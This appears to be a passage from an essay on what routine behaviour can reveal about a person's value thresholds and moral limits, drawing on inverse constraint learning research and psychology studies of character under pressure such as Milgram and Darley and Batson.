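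Once the observer has seen the doctor treat one patient just above the threshold and not treat one just below it, any estimate that fits both decisions is within ε of the true threshold. The chance that none of *m* patients falls in the band just above the threshold is at most (1 − p_c × ε)^m, which is no more than exp(−m × p_c × ε). With the stated number of decisions, this is at most δ/2. The same holds for the band just below, so the chance of missing either band is at most δ.

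Suppose the observer wants to find the threshold to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence. If patients are spread evenly over all probabilities from 0 to 1, p_c is 1 and 185 decisions are enough. If cases near the threshold are a hundred times rarer, p_c is 0.01 and the formula gives 18,445. The time the observer needs grows in direct proportion to the rarity of close cases, but each close case narrows the range as much as it would if such cases were common.

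Laidlaw and Russell also prove that with fewer than log(1/(2δ)) / (8 × p_c × ε) decisions, any method will fail too often on at least some problems. This bound depends on p_c and ε in the same way, so a better method could reduce the required number of decisions only by a constant factor.

If every case is obvious, no number of decisions will reveal a person's threshold for acting. If tests were perfect, each patient's probability of having a disease would be either 0 or 1, so a doctor who treats above a probability of 0.3 would treat exactly the same patients as one who treats above 0.7. Laidlaw and Russell use this argument to prove that for any method, any amount of data and any ε below a quarter, there is some threshold that the method will misjudge by ε or more at least half the time. They call the trade-off "not identifiable" in such cases. They give the example of a traveller who has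 tested negative for a dangerous disease on a test that is never wrong. Nobody would quarantine him, whatever they thought about liberty and public health. If he has some symptoms and no test result, people will disagree, and their decisions reveal how they weigh the two.

An emergency room may see dozens of uncertain cases in a week, so a doctor's routine work could be excellent evidence of what she values. The bookkeeper's ordinary days are more like the cases with perfect tests. The comparison is only partial, though, because everyone agrees that a doctor should treat heart attacks and leave healthy people alone, so in this model only uncertainty can force her to risk one mistake to avoid the other. A bribe can reveal the bookkeeper's values even when she knows exactly what will follow from each choice, because she still has to choose between honesty and money.

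The theorem relies on strong assumptions. The observer has to know how the evidence relates to the right decision, which Laidlaw and Russell admit is rarely true in practice. The cases have to be independent draws from one fixed distribution. The doctor has to minimise her expected loss, although psychologists have found that people often don't. The basic version also assumes that she uses all the evidence perfectly.

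They relax this last assumption in two ways. If a doctor looks only at blood pressure and heart rate, and the observer knows this, the same number of decisions is enough. If he doesn't know which evidence she ignores, he can still find her threshold under further technical conditions, but the number of decisions he needs can grow with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, so halving the error can take about four times as many. Halving the error also takes about four times as many of the bookkeeper's noisy choices, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of their number.

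An observer who knows only that the doctor is close to optimal may be unable to infer her values, even with unlimited data. Laidlaw and Russell construct a case with few patients near the threshold, so a doctor who misplaces it within that range makes few mistakes and still counts as nearly optimal. The observer can't distinguish her from a doctor whose different values make that threshold correct. Similarly, a bookkeeper could do her job almost perfectly for eight years and still be badly mistaken about what her values require when the stakes are high.

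### Rarity and stakes

The offer and a routine choice give an observer the same amount of information about a threshold if they are equally close to it and equally noisy. The offer's rarity is a disadvantage only because the observer sees it once. High stakes matter because they can bring a choice near a threshold that small sums never approach, and because they may make the person less consistent.

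The stakes can also be too high for a choice to reveal much about a person's threshold. Suppose somebody offers the bookkeeper £1 million. She is less likely to get such an offer than one of £1,500, and far more depends on it. But she will almost certainly take the money whether her threshold is £1,000 or £100,000, so the observer will learn no more about which it is than he would from watching her refuse £50.

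## Moral limits that ordinary life never tests

So far we have assumed that a large enough gain would lead the bookkeeper to falsify her accounts, even if nobody ever offered it. She might object that no gain would, because "never falsify accounts" is a limit. A limit rules out an option, whereas a weight only counts against it and can be outweighed. A limit binds when it stops someone from taking an option she would otherwise prefer. If the bookkeeper has such a limit, it did not bind on her 2,000 ordinary days, because she had nothing to gain from falsifying a page.

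Machine-learning researchers have developed ways to infer limits, which they call constraints, from demonstrations, mainly so that robots and cars can learn safety rules that are hard to write down. Their experiments mostly involve obstacles and no-go areas, but the same reasoning applies to moral rules, with the same weaknesses.

### Inferring a limit from what someone never does

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, look for attractive options that a person never takes. The observer has to know the person's goal already, such as getting across a room by a short route. The method then has four steps:

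1. Use the noisy-choice model to work out how likely each course of action would be if nothing were off limits.
2. Discard every candidate limit that the person broke at least once.
3. From the rest, pick the limit that rules out the largest share of the probability found in the first step.
4. Add that limit, recalculate, and repeat until another limit would hardly improve the fit.

The third step works because probabilities have to add up to 1. When a limit rules out an option, that option's probability passes to the remaining ones, including what the person actually did. The limit that rules out the options with the most total probability therefore makes the person's record most likely.

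Suppose the bookkeeper's petty cash is a few pounds short at the end of every month, and all she wants is to get home early. She can find the missing receipt in three hours, invent one in an hour, or spend ten hours rewriting the year's accounts to hide the gap. Let β be 1 per hour. She finds the receipt ten months running.

| Limit the observer adds | Chance that she finds the receipt | Chance of ten such months in a row |
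|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9% | Less than one in a billion |
| Never rewrite the year's accounts | 11.9% | Less than one in a billion |
| Never invent a receipt | 99.9% | 99% |

Suppose an observer watches a woman at work who could get home early by inventing receipts, but never does. He infers that she has a moral limit against inventing them. Rewriting the accounts would never have got her home early, so he has no reason to infer a limit against that too, although she may well think it much worse.

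The fourth step needs a stopping rule because the limit that fits best forbids everything the person didn't do. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding one small limit at a time, each on a single place, action or feature of the environment, and stopping when the gain in fit is small.

The first test of the method used a simulated nine-by-nine grid and 100 demonstrations by agents whose goal was a short route from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right. The method correctly found limits on cells, moves and features, but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. That move leads away from the goal, so agents would hardly ever have made it even if it had been allowed. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very permissive stopping rule, the method could match the agents' behaviour closely, but many of the limits it added did not exist.

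In the second test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor. Scobee and Sastry had learned the walkers' goal from demonstrations in the same space without the obstacle. The method detected an obstacle in the middle of the floor, but it marked only some of the cells the obstacle covered and wrongly marked three others. The result is promising because it comes from real people, but the obstacle stood between them and their goal. The bookkeeper's work would be a comparable test only if someone offered her a bribe every day.

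The mathematics of optimisation explains why the diagonal ban was invisible. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) uses a standard condition that gives each limit a multiplier, which can be read as the rate at which the person would gain if the limit were slightly looser. The multiplier is zero wherever the person stays strictly inside the limit. Her conduct there meets the same conditions as the conduct of someone without the limit, so the limit shows only where she would have gained by breaking it.

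### Lapses, inability and avoidance

Even when behaviour reveals a limit, an observer may mistake what kind it is. Scobee and Sastry give the example of a car that never exceeds 100 km/h because of the law and never accelerates faster than 4 m/s² because of its engine. Their method treats both as constraints. Similarly, an observer who sees only that a bookkeeper never altered the ledger can't tell whether the bookkeeper refused to or had no access to it.

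The method also requires a spotless record. If the bookkeeper invented one receipt in eight years, the second step would discard the limit, leaving the observer with a weaker one or none. *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022) presents a way to infer limits that a person keeps on average. In its example, an agent may use more than 3 units of energy on some trips if its average stays within that limit. This approach copes with lapses, but "falsify few accounts on average" is a strange commitment. It describes how she behaves, while the rule she would say she holds, and would feel guilty about breaking, doesn't allow occasional violations.

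People who take a limit seriously may also keep well away from it. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) finds that constraint learning recovers the set of states from which failure is inevitable, which is larger than the set in which the demonstrator has already failed. If a driver always avoids a tree, the method marks off both the tree and the ground from which the driver could no longer avoid hitting it. By analogy, a bookkeeper who knows she is easily persuaded may refuse even to have lunch with a man who wants her to falsify accounts. An observer who sees her turn down the lunches might therefore never see her turn down a bribe.

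### Why the observer has to know the goal

Someone who never drinks wine may have promised to give it up, or may dislike the taste. In *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) explain that different combinations of rewards and constraints can account for the same demonstrations. Researchers therefore usually assume that they can observe the rewards, and look for the smallest set of constraints that explains what the rewards don't. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) give the same reason in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, and add that even with known rewards, several constraints can fit the same behaviour.

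An observer who is wrong about what someone wants will also be wrong about her moral limits. Suppose the bookkeeper enjoys hunting for lost receipts. Her enjoyment is then enough to explain the three hours, and an observer who thinks she is desperate to get home will credit her with a scruple she may not have. If she badly needs £20,000 but he thinks she is comfortably off, he will make the opposite mistake and think she refused because she didn't care about the money.

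He might learn her goal from situations where the limit plays no part, as Scobee and Sastry did by watching people cross the floor without the obstacle. He can't observe the bookkeeper without her scruples, but he can find out how much she wants money from how much overtime she works and how much she saves. He could also watch the same limit under different goals. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) uses a method that combines several tasks, each with its own known reward. If the bookkeeper refuses to falsify accounts for money, for a promotion and as a favour to her brother, indifference to money can explain only the first refusal.

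### What a binding limit hides

The observer needs to know what the bookkeeper wants to infer her limit. But once a limit binds, her conduct no longer shows how much she wanted what it denied her. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour illustrate this in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) with an agent that repeatedly chooses between two actions. The first is worth 0 to the agent and the second is worth 2, but a limit caps the second at three-quarters of its choices.

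Imagine a man who likes wine with dinner but allows himself wine on at most three evenings in four. With β equal to 1, the noisy-choice model predicts that without the cap he would drink on e²/(1 + e²), or 88%, of evenings. With the cap, he drinks on 75%. The same calculation for other strengths of desire gives:

| How much more he values an evening with wine | Evenings with wine, no cap | Evenings with wine, capped at 75% |
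|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 62% |
| 1 | 73% | 73% |
| 2 | 88% | 75% |
| 5 | 99% | 75% |

An observer who doesn't know about the cap will infer from the 75% that the gap is log 3, or about 1.1. An observer who does know can conclude only that the gap is at least 1.1, so the man could be mildly fond of wine or think about it all day.

The bookkeeper's limit is a cap of zero, which hides even more. If she would not falsify accounts for any reason, she would refuse the £20,000 whether she despised the money or was desperate for it. As Sen's objection to revealed preference implied, an observer needs evidence beyond her refusal to learn whether it was a sacrifice.

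Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour note that an observer might ignore an agent's limits and treat their effects as part of the reward. On their assumptions, some adjusted reward always reproduces the agent's behaviour in the original situation, but it can fail when the situation changes. If the man gives up his rule, the observer who inferred a gap of 1.1 will still expect wine on 75% of evenings, when the correct figure is 88%. They prove that, under certain technical conditions, a learned reward will make correct predictions under any change of limits and small changes in the environment only if it matches the true reward up to a constant. The observer can learn such a reward if he knows enough in advance about its form and if nothing in that form could mimic the effect of the limit.

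*When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) studies a practical version of the problem, in which a clumsy interface prevents skilled people from showing a robot the best way to do a task. Its method measures progress towards the goal instead of copying the person's actions, so the robot can find a more efficient way once the restriction is gone. That is sensible when the restriction is a bad joystick, but a machine that treated the bookkeeper's scruples the same way would learn that her goal was to get home early and would invent receipts to achieve it.

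### Counting real opportunities

How much does a clean record say about someone who may or may not have a limit? Statisticians have a shortcut called the rule of three. If a person breaks a limit in a proportion *p* of her opportunities, and these are independent, the chance that she never breaks it in *n* of them is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

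The approximation works when *n* is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If the true rate were higher than this *p*, a clean record would occur less than 5% of the time, so the observer can put the rate below *p* with 95% confidence.

| Opportunities without a breach | Upper bound on the breach rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 2,000 | 0.15% |

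The last row doesn't apply to the bookkeeper, because days without an offer are not opportunities to accept a bribe. People with no moral limit would also have signed honest pages on those days. If she has refused one bribe, *n* is 1, and the rule barely narrows the estimate of how often she would accept similar bribes. Even a bookkeeper who refused one serious offer a year for 40 years might accept about 7% of such offers.

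One refusal looked far more informative in the earlier calculation, where it favoured a threshold of £100,000 over one of £1,000 by a factor of 149. That calculation compared only two thresholds and assumed the observer knew how sharply a person's chance of refusing falls as the offer grows. The rule of three doesn't need that assumption, but it requires the opportunities to be alike. Three hundred refusals of £50 limit how often she would take £50, but not how often she would take £20,000. Here too, the observer needs to know her goal, because only days that offered something she wanted count as opportunities.

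### Absolute limits and very heavy weights

People claim that their protected values set absolute limits, which they would not cross for any offer. But a finite record of refusals cannot show whether a limit is absolute or whether the value only slightly outweighs the largest offer the person refused. Only a breach could settle the question, by showing that the limit was not absolute.

In an example from the survey by Liu and colleagues, a traveller can take a short path worth 10 that passes through a certain place, or a longer path worth 9 that avoids it. She always takes the longer one. The place may be off limits to her, or passing through it may carry a penalty of 1.5, which lowers the short path's value to 8.5. Both explanations fit everything she has done.

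Suppose she now faces the same two paths somewhere else, where the longer one is worth only 8. If the place on the short path is off limits, she still takes the longer path. If it only carries a penalty, she takes the short path, which is still worth 8.5 after the penalty. Any penalty greater than 1 would have fitted her earlier behaviour, so the observer can't use that behaviour to predict what she will do here.

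The difference between an absolute limit and a finite weight doesn't matter while the stakes stay within the range the person has already faced. A machine that keeps the bookkeeper's accounts would turn down £20,000 whether it treated her honesty as absolute or as worth £25,000. At £30,000, the machine with the finite weight would accept, and if her limit really is absolute, she would never have done that. But if she would change one address in the accounts to hide a family from a man who means to kill them, the machine with the absolute limit would wrongly refuse, and that mistake could be much worse.

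Uncertainty also complicates absolute limits. Gaurav and colleagues point out that when outcomes depend partly on chance, an agent can rarely eliminate the risk of breaking a constraint. A bookkeeper who refused to run any risk of signing a false figure could never sign anything, because every page might contain an error. Her limit must therefore be narrower than it sounds. It might forbid only figures she knows to be false, or figures she has not checked carefully enough, and we can't tell which by watching her sign ordinary, honest pages.

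### Learning limits from fewer demonstrations

Recent methods extract more from each demonstration. One from 2024, described in the survey, infers a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one, with whatever level of confidence the designer chooses. It can also indicate when enough demonstrations have been collected. With few demonstrations, the method errs on the side of caution and forbids some things the person would have allowed.

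Zhang and colleagues' October 2026 method needs no examples of anyone breaking the limit. It first learns from safe demonstrations how the robot responds to its controls. It then generates alternatives that are close to what the demonstrator did but would have earned a higher reward, and treats her not choosing them as evidence of a limit. Zhang and colleagues report that in simulated robot tasks it recovered constraints better, and with less data, than existing methods that also learn from fixed records. The main version still assumes a known reward.

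This would help with the petty cash, where inventing a receipt would have paid her more every time. It would do little for the 2,000 ordinary days. A program could generate thousands of false pages that the bookkeeper might have signed, but none of them would have earned her anything. It could also generate a day on which somebody offered her £20,000, but nobody made that offer, so she never turned it down.

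Choosing the situations is more promising. In *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025) infer unknown limits only from the points where a demonstrator presses up against them. Their program tracks which part of the estimated limit is most uncertain, then picks starting points and destinations that should make the best route run along that part. In simulations and on a real robot arm with seven joints, this located the limits more accurately than picking at random. The bookkeeper's employer could likewise arrange the offer himself, but probably only once or twice before she guessed who was behind it.

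## Whether everyday conduct predicts conduct under pressure

Psychologists can test conduct under pressure better than an employer can, because they can stage a temptation or an emergency for dozens of people who don't expect one. If they also know how those people usually behave, they can measure how well everyday conduct predicts what people do in the staged situation. Few studies have done both. Most record either many small acts and no costly one, or a costly act by someone whose earlier life the researchers have to reconstruct.

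### Honesty from one setting to the next

Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May published *Studies in the Nature of Character*, a study of small acts, between 1928 and 1930. Croom (2015), in *Aristotelian Moral Psychology and the Situationist Challenge*, gives the sample as 10,865 children, mostly aged 8 to 16, from 23 communities across the United States. Hartshorne and May used 33 tests of honesty, self-control and altruism in classrooms, at home, at play and in athletics. In some honesty tests, children marked their own papers without knowing that the researchers had copied their original answers.

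Results on any two tests correlated at only about 0.20 on average. If half the children cheated on each test, a correlation of that size would mean that about 60% of those who were honest on one test would be honest on another, compared with about 40% of those who had cheated. A teacher who caught a boy copying in arithmetic would have learned only a little about whether he would lie about his time in a race.

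Croom thinks critics of character have made too much of this figure. When Hartshorne, May and a colleague added up each child's results on the helpfulness tests, the total correlated at 0.61 with the child's reputation for helpfulness. Much of the improvement comes from combining tests. Single tests of altruism correlated with one another at 0.23, and by the Spearman–Brown formula a total of five such tests has a reliability of about 0.60. Croom adds that people's conduct becomes more consistent as they grow up, so a study of children probably understates how consistent adults are.

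The bookkeeper's 2,000 days are largely one situation repeated. Krahe reports in *Personality and Social Psychology* that Walter Mischel and Philip Peake studied friendliness and conscientiousness in 1982. They found that people behaved in much the same way when the same or a similar situation recurred, but showed little consistency across different situations.

Krahe distinguishes relative consistency, in which people keep their rank order from one situation to the next, from absolute consistency, in which each person's behaviour stays the same. A correlation measures relative consistency, but an observer of commitments wants to know about absolute consistency. If an offer of £20,000 made every bookkeeper in an office less scrupulous but left their ranking unchanged, their relative consistency would be perfect, even though all of them might take the money.

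*Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* concludes that both sides of psychology's long debate were right. It argues that traits predict a person's behaviour at a given moment rather weakly, but predict her typical conduct over long periods very well. This is consistent with the limit on how accurately a single act can be predicted from many others.

Close supervision can hide real differences between people. Time magazine reported on tests that May gave to 245 pupils at a Manhattan school, in which 3% cheated while instructors watched them closely. When the instructors left the room or stopped paying attention, more of them cheated. An observer who saw only the supervised exams would have had almost no way to tell which pupils would cheat when unwatched.

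The children in all these studies had little to lose by being honest beyond, perhaps, a better mark or a win at a party game. The results therefore show how well conduct under one small temptation predicts conduct under another. If that link is weak for single acts, there is no reason to expect a stronger one between a single ordinary act and one that requires a large sacrifice.

### Hurry, bystanders and authority

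Darley and Batson (1973), in *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, came closer to the ideal design because they questioned people first and staged an emergency later. They gave 67 students at Princeton Theological Seminary questionnaires about whether they treated religion as a means to other things, as an end in itself, or as a search for meaning. In December 1970 they called students back one at a time to prepare a short talk, either about careers for seminary graduates or about the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller helps a robbery victim whom two religious officials have passed by.

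Each student had to walk to the building next door to record the talk. On the way, he passed a man slumped in a doorway, who coughed twice and groaned. An assistant had told some students that they were late, some that they should go right over, and others that they had a few minutes to spare. Darley and Batson analysed the results for 40 students. They report percentages, and the group sizes follow from their average scores:

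| Degree of hurry | Students | Students who offered help |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 8 | 5 (63%) |
| Medium | 22 | 10 (45%) |
| High | 10 | 1 (10%) |

Only hurry clearly affected whether the students helped. Of those about to speak on the Good Samaritan, 53% helped, compared with 29% of the others, but in so small a sample that gap could easily be chance. Several students on their way to speak about the parable stepped over the man. None of the three measures of religiosity predicted who would help.

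This last result is poor evidence that character doesn't matter. With 40 people, an observed correlation near zero is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.3, which includes the 0.20 that Hartshorne and May found between single tests. Darley and Batson also measured students' religious beliefs, not how they had treated people. Their study is still good evidence that hurry matters.

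The interviews afterwards are more useful for understanding commitment. Almost all the hurried students mentioned that the man might have needed help, but many had realised this only after passing him. Darley and Batson concluded that these students had not seen the situation in the alley as calling for an ethical decision. This fits Murdoch's view that moral failure often begins with not looking properly. But an observer would have been wrong to treat the students' behaviour as a choice between helping and being on time.

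Other students seemed anxious when they arrived, as if they had decided to walk on and felt bad about it. They were hurrying because somebody was waiting for them, so Darley and Batson suggest that "conflict, rather than callousness" explains why they didn't stop. Stopping would have been a small inconvenience, but the need also seemed small, and a student who valued both helping strangers and keeping his word might have stopped or walked on.

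Darley and Batson did find a link with religious outlook among the 16 students who helped. Those who scored high on religion as a search for meaning tended to offer more tentative help, and to listen when the man said he was all right. More orthodox students were more likely to insist on taking him for coffee or telling him about Christ, and some would not leave until he had asked several times. Darley and Batson proposed that the situation governs the instant decision to help, while personality shapes the slower decisions about how to do it. Aristotle thought the opposite, that sudden acts come from character and slow ones may come from calculation. A sample of 16 is too small to settle the matter, and the researchers noticed this pattern only after their original predictions about religiosity had failed.

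The presence of other people can matter as much as hurry. In an experiment Bibb Latané and Judith Rodin published in 1969, participants heard a crash and a woman's cries of pain from the next room. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016), 70% of those who were alone tried to help, compared with 7% of those sitting with a stranger who did nothing.

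Findings from real emergencies are rather different. In a 2019 study, also described in the encyclopedia, Richard Philpot and colleagues analysed 219 CCTV recordings of public aggression in the Netherlands, South Africa and the United Kingdom. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of them. That is reassuring for victims, but it doesn't help much in predicting what a particular bystander will do, because the recordings showed about 16 bystanders on average and fewer than four who intervened.

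Stanley Milgram's experiments, which began at Yale in 1961, put people under more direct pressure. Each participant thought he was helping with research on learning. An experimenter told him to give another man an electric shock for each wrong answer, raising the voltage every time. The other man was Milgram's accomplice and received no shocks. In the version the encyclopedia describes, the accomplice was screaming and demanding his release by 270 volts, and 80% of participants went at least that far. About 65% continued to 450 volts, which they supposedly believed could kill him.

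A participant who refused lost no money, because Milgram had told everyone that they would be paid just for turning up. But refusing required an awkward confrontation with a man in a lab coat. If that was enough to keep most people pressing the switches, an observer who judges how hard a choice is by the money at stake may badly underestimate the difficulty. The bookkeeper might find it easier to refuse the £20,000 than to refuse her own manager, who could ask her to change a figure without offering her anything.

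In one version of Milgram's obedience experiment, two experimenters gave contradictory orders at 150 volts, and participants stopped there or one step later. Their behaviour was so similar that this version is nearly useless for telling them apart. In the standard version, 65% obeyed to the end and 35% refused, which is close to the even split at which a choice reveals most about the chooser. The standard version would be a good test of whether ordinary conduct predicts refusal if researchers knew enough about how the participants usually behaved.

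Jerry Burger repeated Milgram's obedience experiment in a 2009 paper but stopped everyone at 150 volts for ethical reasons. At that point, 70% were ready to continue, compared with 82.5% in Milgram's version, and Burger found only limited signs that empathy made a difference. Laurent Bègue and colleagues (2015) telephoned 66 people eight months after they had taken part in a French version staged as a television game show. People who scored higher on agreeableness and conscientiousness had tended to give stronger shocks. Those with a history of political activism had tended to give weaker ones, at least among women.

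If this result holds up, it will be harder to infer commitment from a record of pleasant, dutiful behaviour. Agreeable and conscientious people get on with others and do what is expected of them. This makes them honest and kind on most days, but it may have made them more likely to obey orders in Milgram's laboratory. However, Bègue and colleagues had a small sample and measured personality after the experiment.

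Critics have also questioned whether Milgram's participants believed the shocks were real. Gina Perry and colleagues (2020) found in his records that people who were sure they were real were more likely to refuse. The 65% figure may therefore overstate how many people would knowingly give a stranger severe shocks when told to.

### What Harman and Doris concluded

From about 1998, the philosophers Gilbert Harman and John Doris used such experiments to argue against the idea that most people have virtues like compassion or honesty. According to the encyclopedia, they were attacking the idea of global character traits, which are dispositions that reliably show in behaviour across many situations where they are relevant. For example, a person with global honesty is honest with the tax office, with her husband and at cards.

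Besides citing how badly people behaved, Harman and Doris pointed out that behaviour depended on things with no moral significance, such as whether someone had just found a coin in a phone booth. In the 1972 experiment they cited, 88% of people who found a coin helped a stranger pick up dropped papers, compared with 4% of the rest, though later attempts to reproduce this had difficulty. They argued that a compassionate person would help without finding a coin, and concluded that the evidence justifies believing that most people lack the traditional virtues and vices. Harman suggested that there may be no such thing as character.

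Situationists allow for local traits, which are reliable within a narrow range of situations. Tully's *Situationism and Virtue Ethics* gives the example of being sociable at office parties. Similarly, a bookkeeper might be honest in her accounts but lie about her age.

Some of their opponents object to the evidence. Tully mentions the familiar complaint that a single performance is weak evidence of a disposition. Others accept the results but explain them differently. A participant who obeyed Milgram may have been compassionate but let loyalty to the experiment outweigh that compassion. The psychologists John Sabini and Maury Silver thought that many of these experiments exposed a fear of embarrassment that is stronger than people realise. Such a fear is unflattering, but it is part of what people are like, so it hardly shows that character is an illusion.

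Defenders of virtue ethics most often reply that virtue was always supposed to be rare. Kupperman (2001), in *The Indispensability of Character*, finds this view in Plato's *Republic*. One of its characters suggests that nobody who owned a ring of invisibility would stay honest. Near the end, a man who has lived decently in a well-run city chooses to be a tyrant in his next life. Plato explains that the man had been good from habit, without understanding why. Kupperman likewise takes Milgram's results as evidence that most people behave well in familiar circumstances and become unreliable in strange ones.

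Kupperman thinks people who behave well mainly to fit in are especially unreliable when good conduct no longer wins approval. His examples are the choices people faced in occupied Europe and those of someone who joins a brokerage where normal practice conflicts with the morals she grew up with. The bookkeeper's colleagues approve of honest accounts, so her record doesn't show how much her honesty depends on their approval.

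He also repeats a story he heard from the anthropologist Richard Shweder. When researchers ran the Milgram experiment at Princeton, one student walked out at the start, and that student also exposed the massacre of villagers at My Lai during the Vietnam War. The story is second-hand and concerns only one person. It also connects two acts of defiance, so it isn't evidence of how the student behaved on a normal day.

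### Traits and commitments

A person can have a commitment without having a global trait. The bookkeeper can be committed to honest accounts even if she cheats at cards. Kupperman allows for this by describing character partly as a set of constraints that apply to a limited range of choices. Someone may be changeable in her friendships and her taste in art but still have a constraint against deliberately hurting people she cares about. Low correlations between tests of honesty in different settings would not be evidence against such a constraint, because nobody claimed that it applied in all of them.

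Doris argues that traits are local. The more local they are, the less an observer can infer about a high-stakes choice from routine behaviour. If honesty divides into narrow dispositions, such as honesty with accounts and honesty at cards, it may also divide into honesty when there is nothing to gain and honesty when there is £20,000 to gain.

The experiments also don't show that commitments are rare. Few students entering the seminary are likely to have committed to stopping for every man in a doorway, and many of Milgram's participants had probably never thought about what they would do if a scientist told them to hurt someone. Someone who has already decided never to take a bribe may behave differently from someone who faces the question for the first time. Kupperman points out that when people describe their own character, they are partly resolving to live up to the description. A prediction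 based only on past conduct would leave out that resolution.

### Rescuers, donors and heroes

Another approach is to start with people who clearly accepted great personal risk and ask what set them apart. For *The Altruistic Personality* (1988), Samuel and Pearl Oliner and their colleagues interviewed 406 people who had rescued Jews in Nazi Europe and 126 people who had lived in the same countries but had not. Rescuers more often remembered parents who explained why something was wrong instead of hitting them, and who taught them that moral duties extend to outsiders. They also reported a stronger sense of responsibility for people beyond their own group.

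This is some of the best evidence that everyday attitudes are associated with conduct in extreme situations. But the interviews leave out rescuers whom the Germans caught and killed, and those whom nobody could later identify. They also took place around forty years after the war. A woman who received a medal for hiding a family for two years may remember her father's lessons about kindness more clearly because she hid them. Similarly, if the bookkeeper refused the bribe, her friends would probably recall signs of her integrity that they would otherwise have forgotten.

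Federico Varese and Meir Yaish reanalysed the Oliners' data in *The Importance of Being Asked* (2000) and found that people were much more likely to help if someone asked them directly. About 96% of those who reported such a request had helped. The Oliners deliberately interviewed about three times as many rescuers as non-rescuers, so this figure doesn't show that almost anyone would have hidden a refugee who asked.

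A sample made up mostly of rescuers can greatly exaggerate how often people help when asked. Suppose, for illustration, that 270 of the 406 rescuers and 11 of the 126 non-rescuers had been asked to help. Then 270 of the 281 people asked, or 96%, were rescuers. Now suppose that only one person in 1,000 in the whole population was a rescuer, and that the same proportions of rescuers and non-rescuers had been asked. Among 1,000 people, about 0.67 rescuers and 87 non-rescuers would have been asked, so fewer than 1% of the people asked would have helped. They would still be about 20 times as likely to help as people who were not asked.

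A family looking for somewhere to hide had to guess who would take them in, and a wrong guess could be fatal. They presumably relied on what they knew of people's everyday conduct, such as who had stayed friendly after the occupation began. If so, whom they asked depended partly on how people had already behaved, which makes it hard to separate the effect of being asked from the effect of character. People who turned a family away may also have forgotten the request or preferred not to mention it to an interviewer.

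Abigail Marsh and colleagues (2014) compared 19 people who had given a kidney to a stranger with 20 people who had not. On average, the donors' right amygdala, a part of the brain involved in responding to other people's fear, was larger and reacted more strongly to photographs of frightened faces. Most people give up less money for people they are less close to. In a 2017 study from the same group, the donors' generosity fell much less steeply between close friends and strangers.

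People who had given a kidney to a stranger were also more generous than others when sharing modest sums with strangers, which is close to ordinary conduct. But the samples were small, and the researchers tested the donors after the operation. Giving a kidney may have led donors to see themselves as people who care about strangers, and so to share more money. Hospitals also screen donors carefully and turn many volunteers away, so the donors in these studies had all passed a medical and psychological assessment. To find out whether generosity predicts donation, researchers would have to measure generosity in a very large number of people and wait, because hardly any of them will ever donate.

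David Rand and Ziv Epstein (2014) studied people who risked their lives with much less time to think. They collected statements from 51 winners of the Carnegie Hero Medal, which honours civilians in the United States and Canada who take extraordinary risks to save others. Several hundred online participants judged how far each hero had acted on intuition or reflection. The participants rated the statements as overwhelmingly intuitive, even when the hero would have had time to reflect. Software that counted types of words gave similar results.

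Rand and Epstein suggest that helping usually benefits the helper in daily life, so people who get used to it may help automatically even when it could kill them. If they are right, heroic rescues come from a habit formed in ordinary situations, and everyday conduct should predict them. This idea fits the views of Aristotle and Murdoch. However, the study didn't measure the heroes' everyday conduct, and it had no comparison group of people who faced the same emergencies but didn't attempt a rescue. Those people might have acted on intuition too. The heroes also gave their accounts after a success that everyone admired, when it is natural to remember having "just done it" and modest to say so.

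### Choices at very large stakes

In all these cases, researchers had to find people after the event, but on the British game show *Golden Balls* they could watch people make their choices. At the end of the show, two contestants each secretly chose to split or steal a jackpot. If both split, they shared it. If only one stole, that contestant took everything, and if both stole, neither got anything. A contestant could therefore never earn more by splitting than by stealing, whatever the other player did. Martijn van den Assem, Dennie van Dolder and Richard Thaler (2012) studied 287 episodes with an average jackpot of more than £13,000.

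Contestants split 53% of the time, close to the rate researchers often see in laboratory games played for a few pounds. So people in general did not abandon fairness when a year's savings were at stake. As jackpots grew, cooperation fell at first and then stayed fairly level at around half.

The researchers think contestants judged a jackpot by comparing it with the much larger sums they had seen earlier in the show. A few hundred pounds would be a lot of money in a laboratory experiment, but it looked trivial by comparison. The experiments by Yamagishi and colleagues in Tokyo also supported this.

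But each pair of contestants played for only one jackpot, so the programme can't show whether the people who shared £10,000 would also have shared £10. Different people might cooperate at different stakes even if the average rate stays the same. Contestants also played in front of a studio audience, with their families watching at home, so some of those who split may have wanted to avoid being seen to steal. The bookkeeper's private offer would not test that motive.

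Rare, extreme outcomes may influence choices in ways that common ones don't reveal. In a recent experiment, 20 rats each made about 6,000 choices among four options, and on fewer than 1% of trials a choice could bring a huge reward of sugar pellets or a very long time-out. A standard learning model, which treats such outcomes like any others, fitted almost all the rats' choices poorly. For 17 rats, the best-fitting model weighted extreme outcomes separately. Most of the rats avoided the long time-outs much more consistently than they sought the large rewards, even though this meant worse results on ordinary trials.

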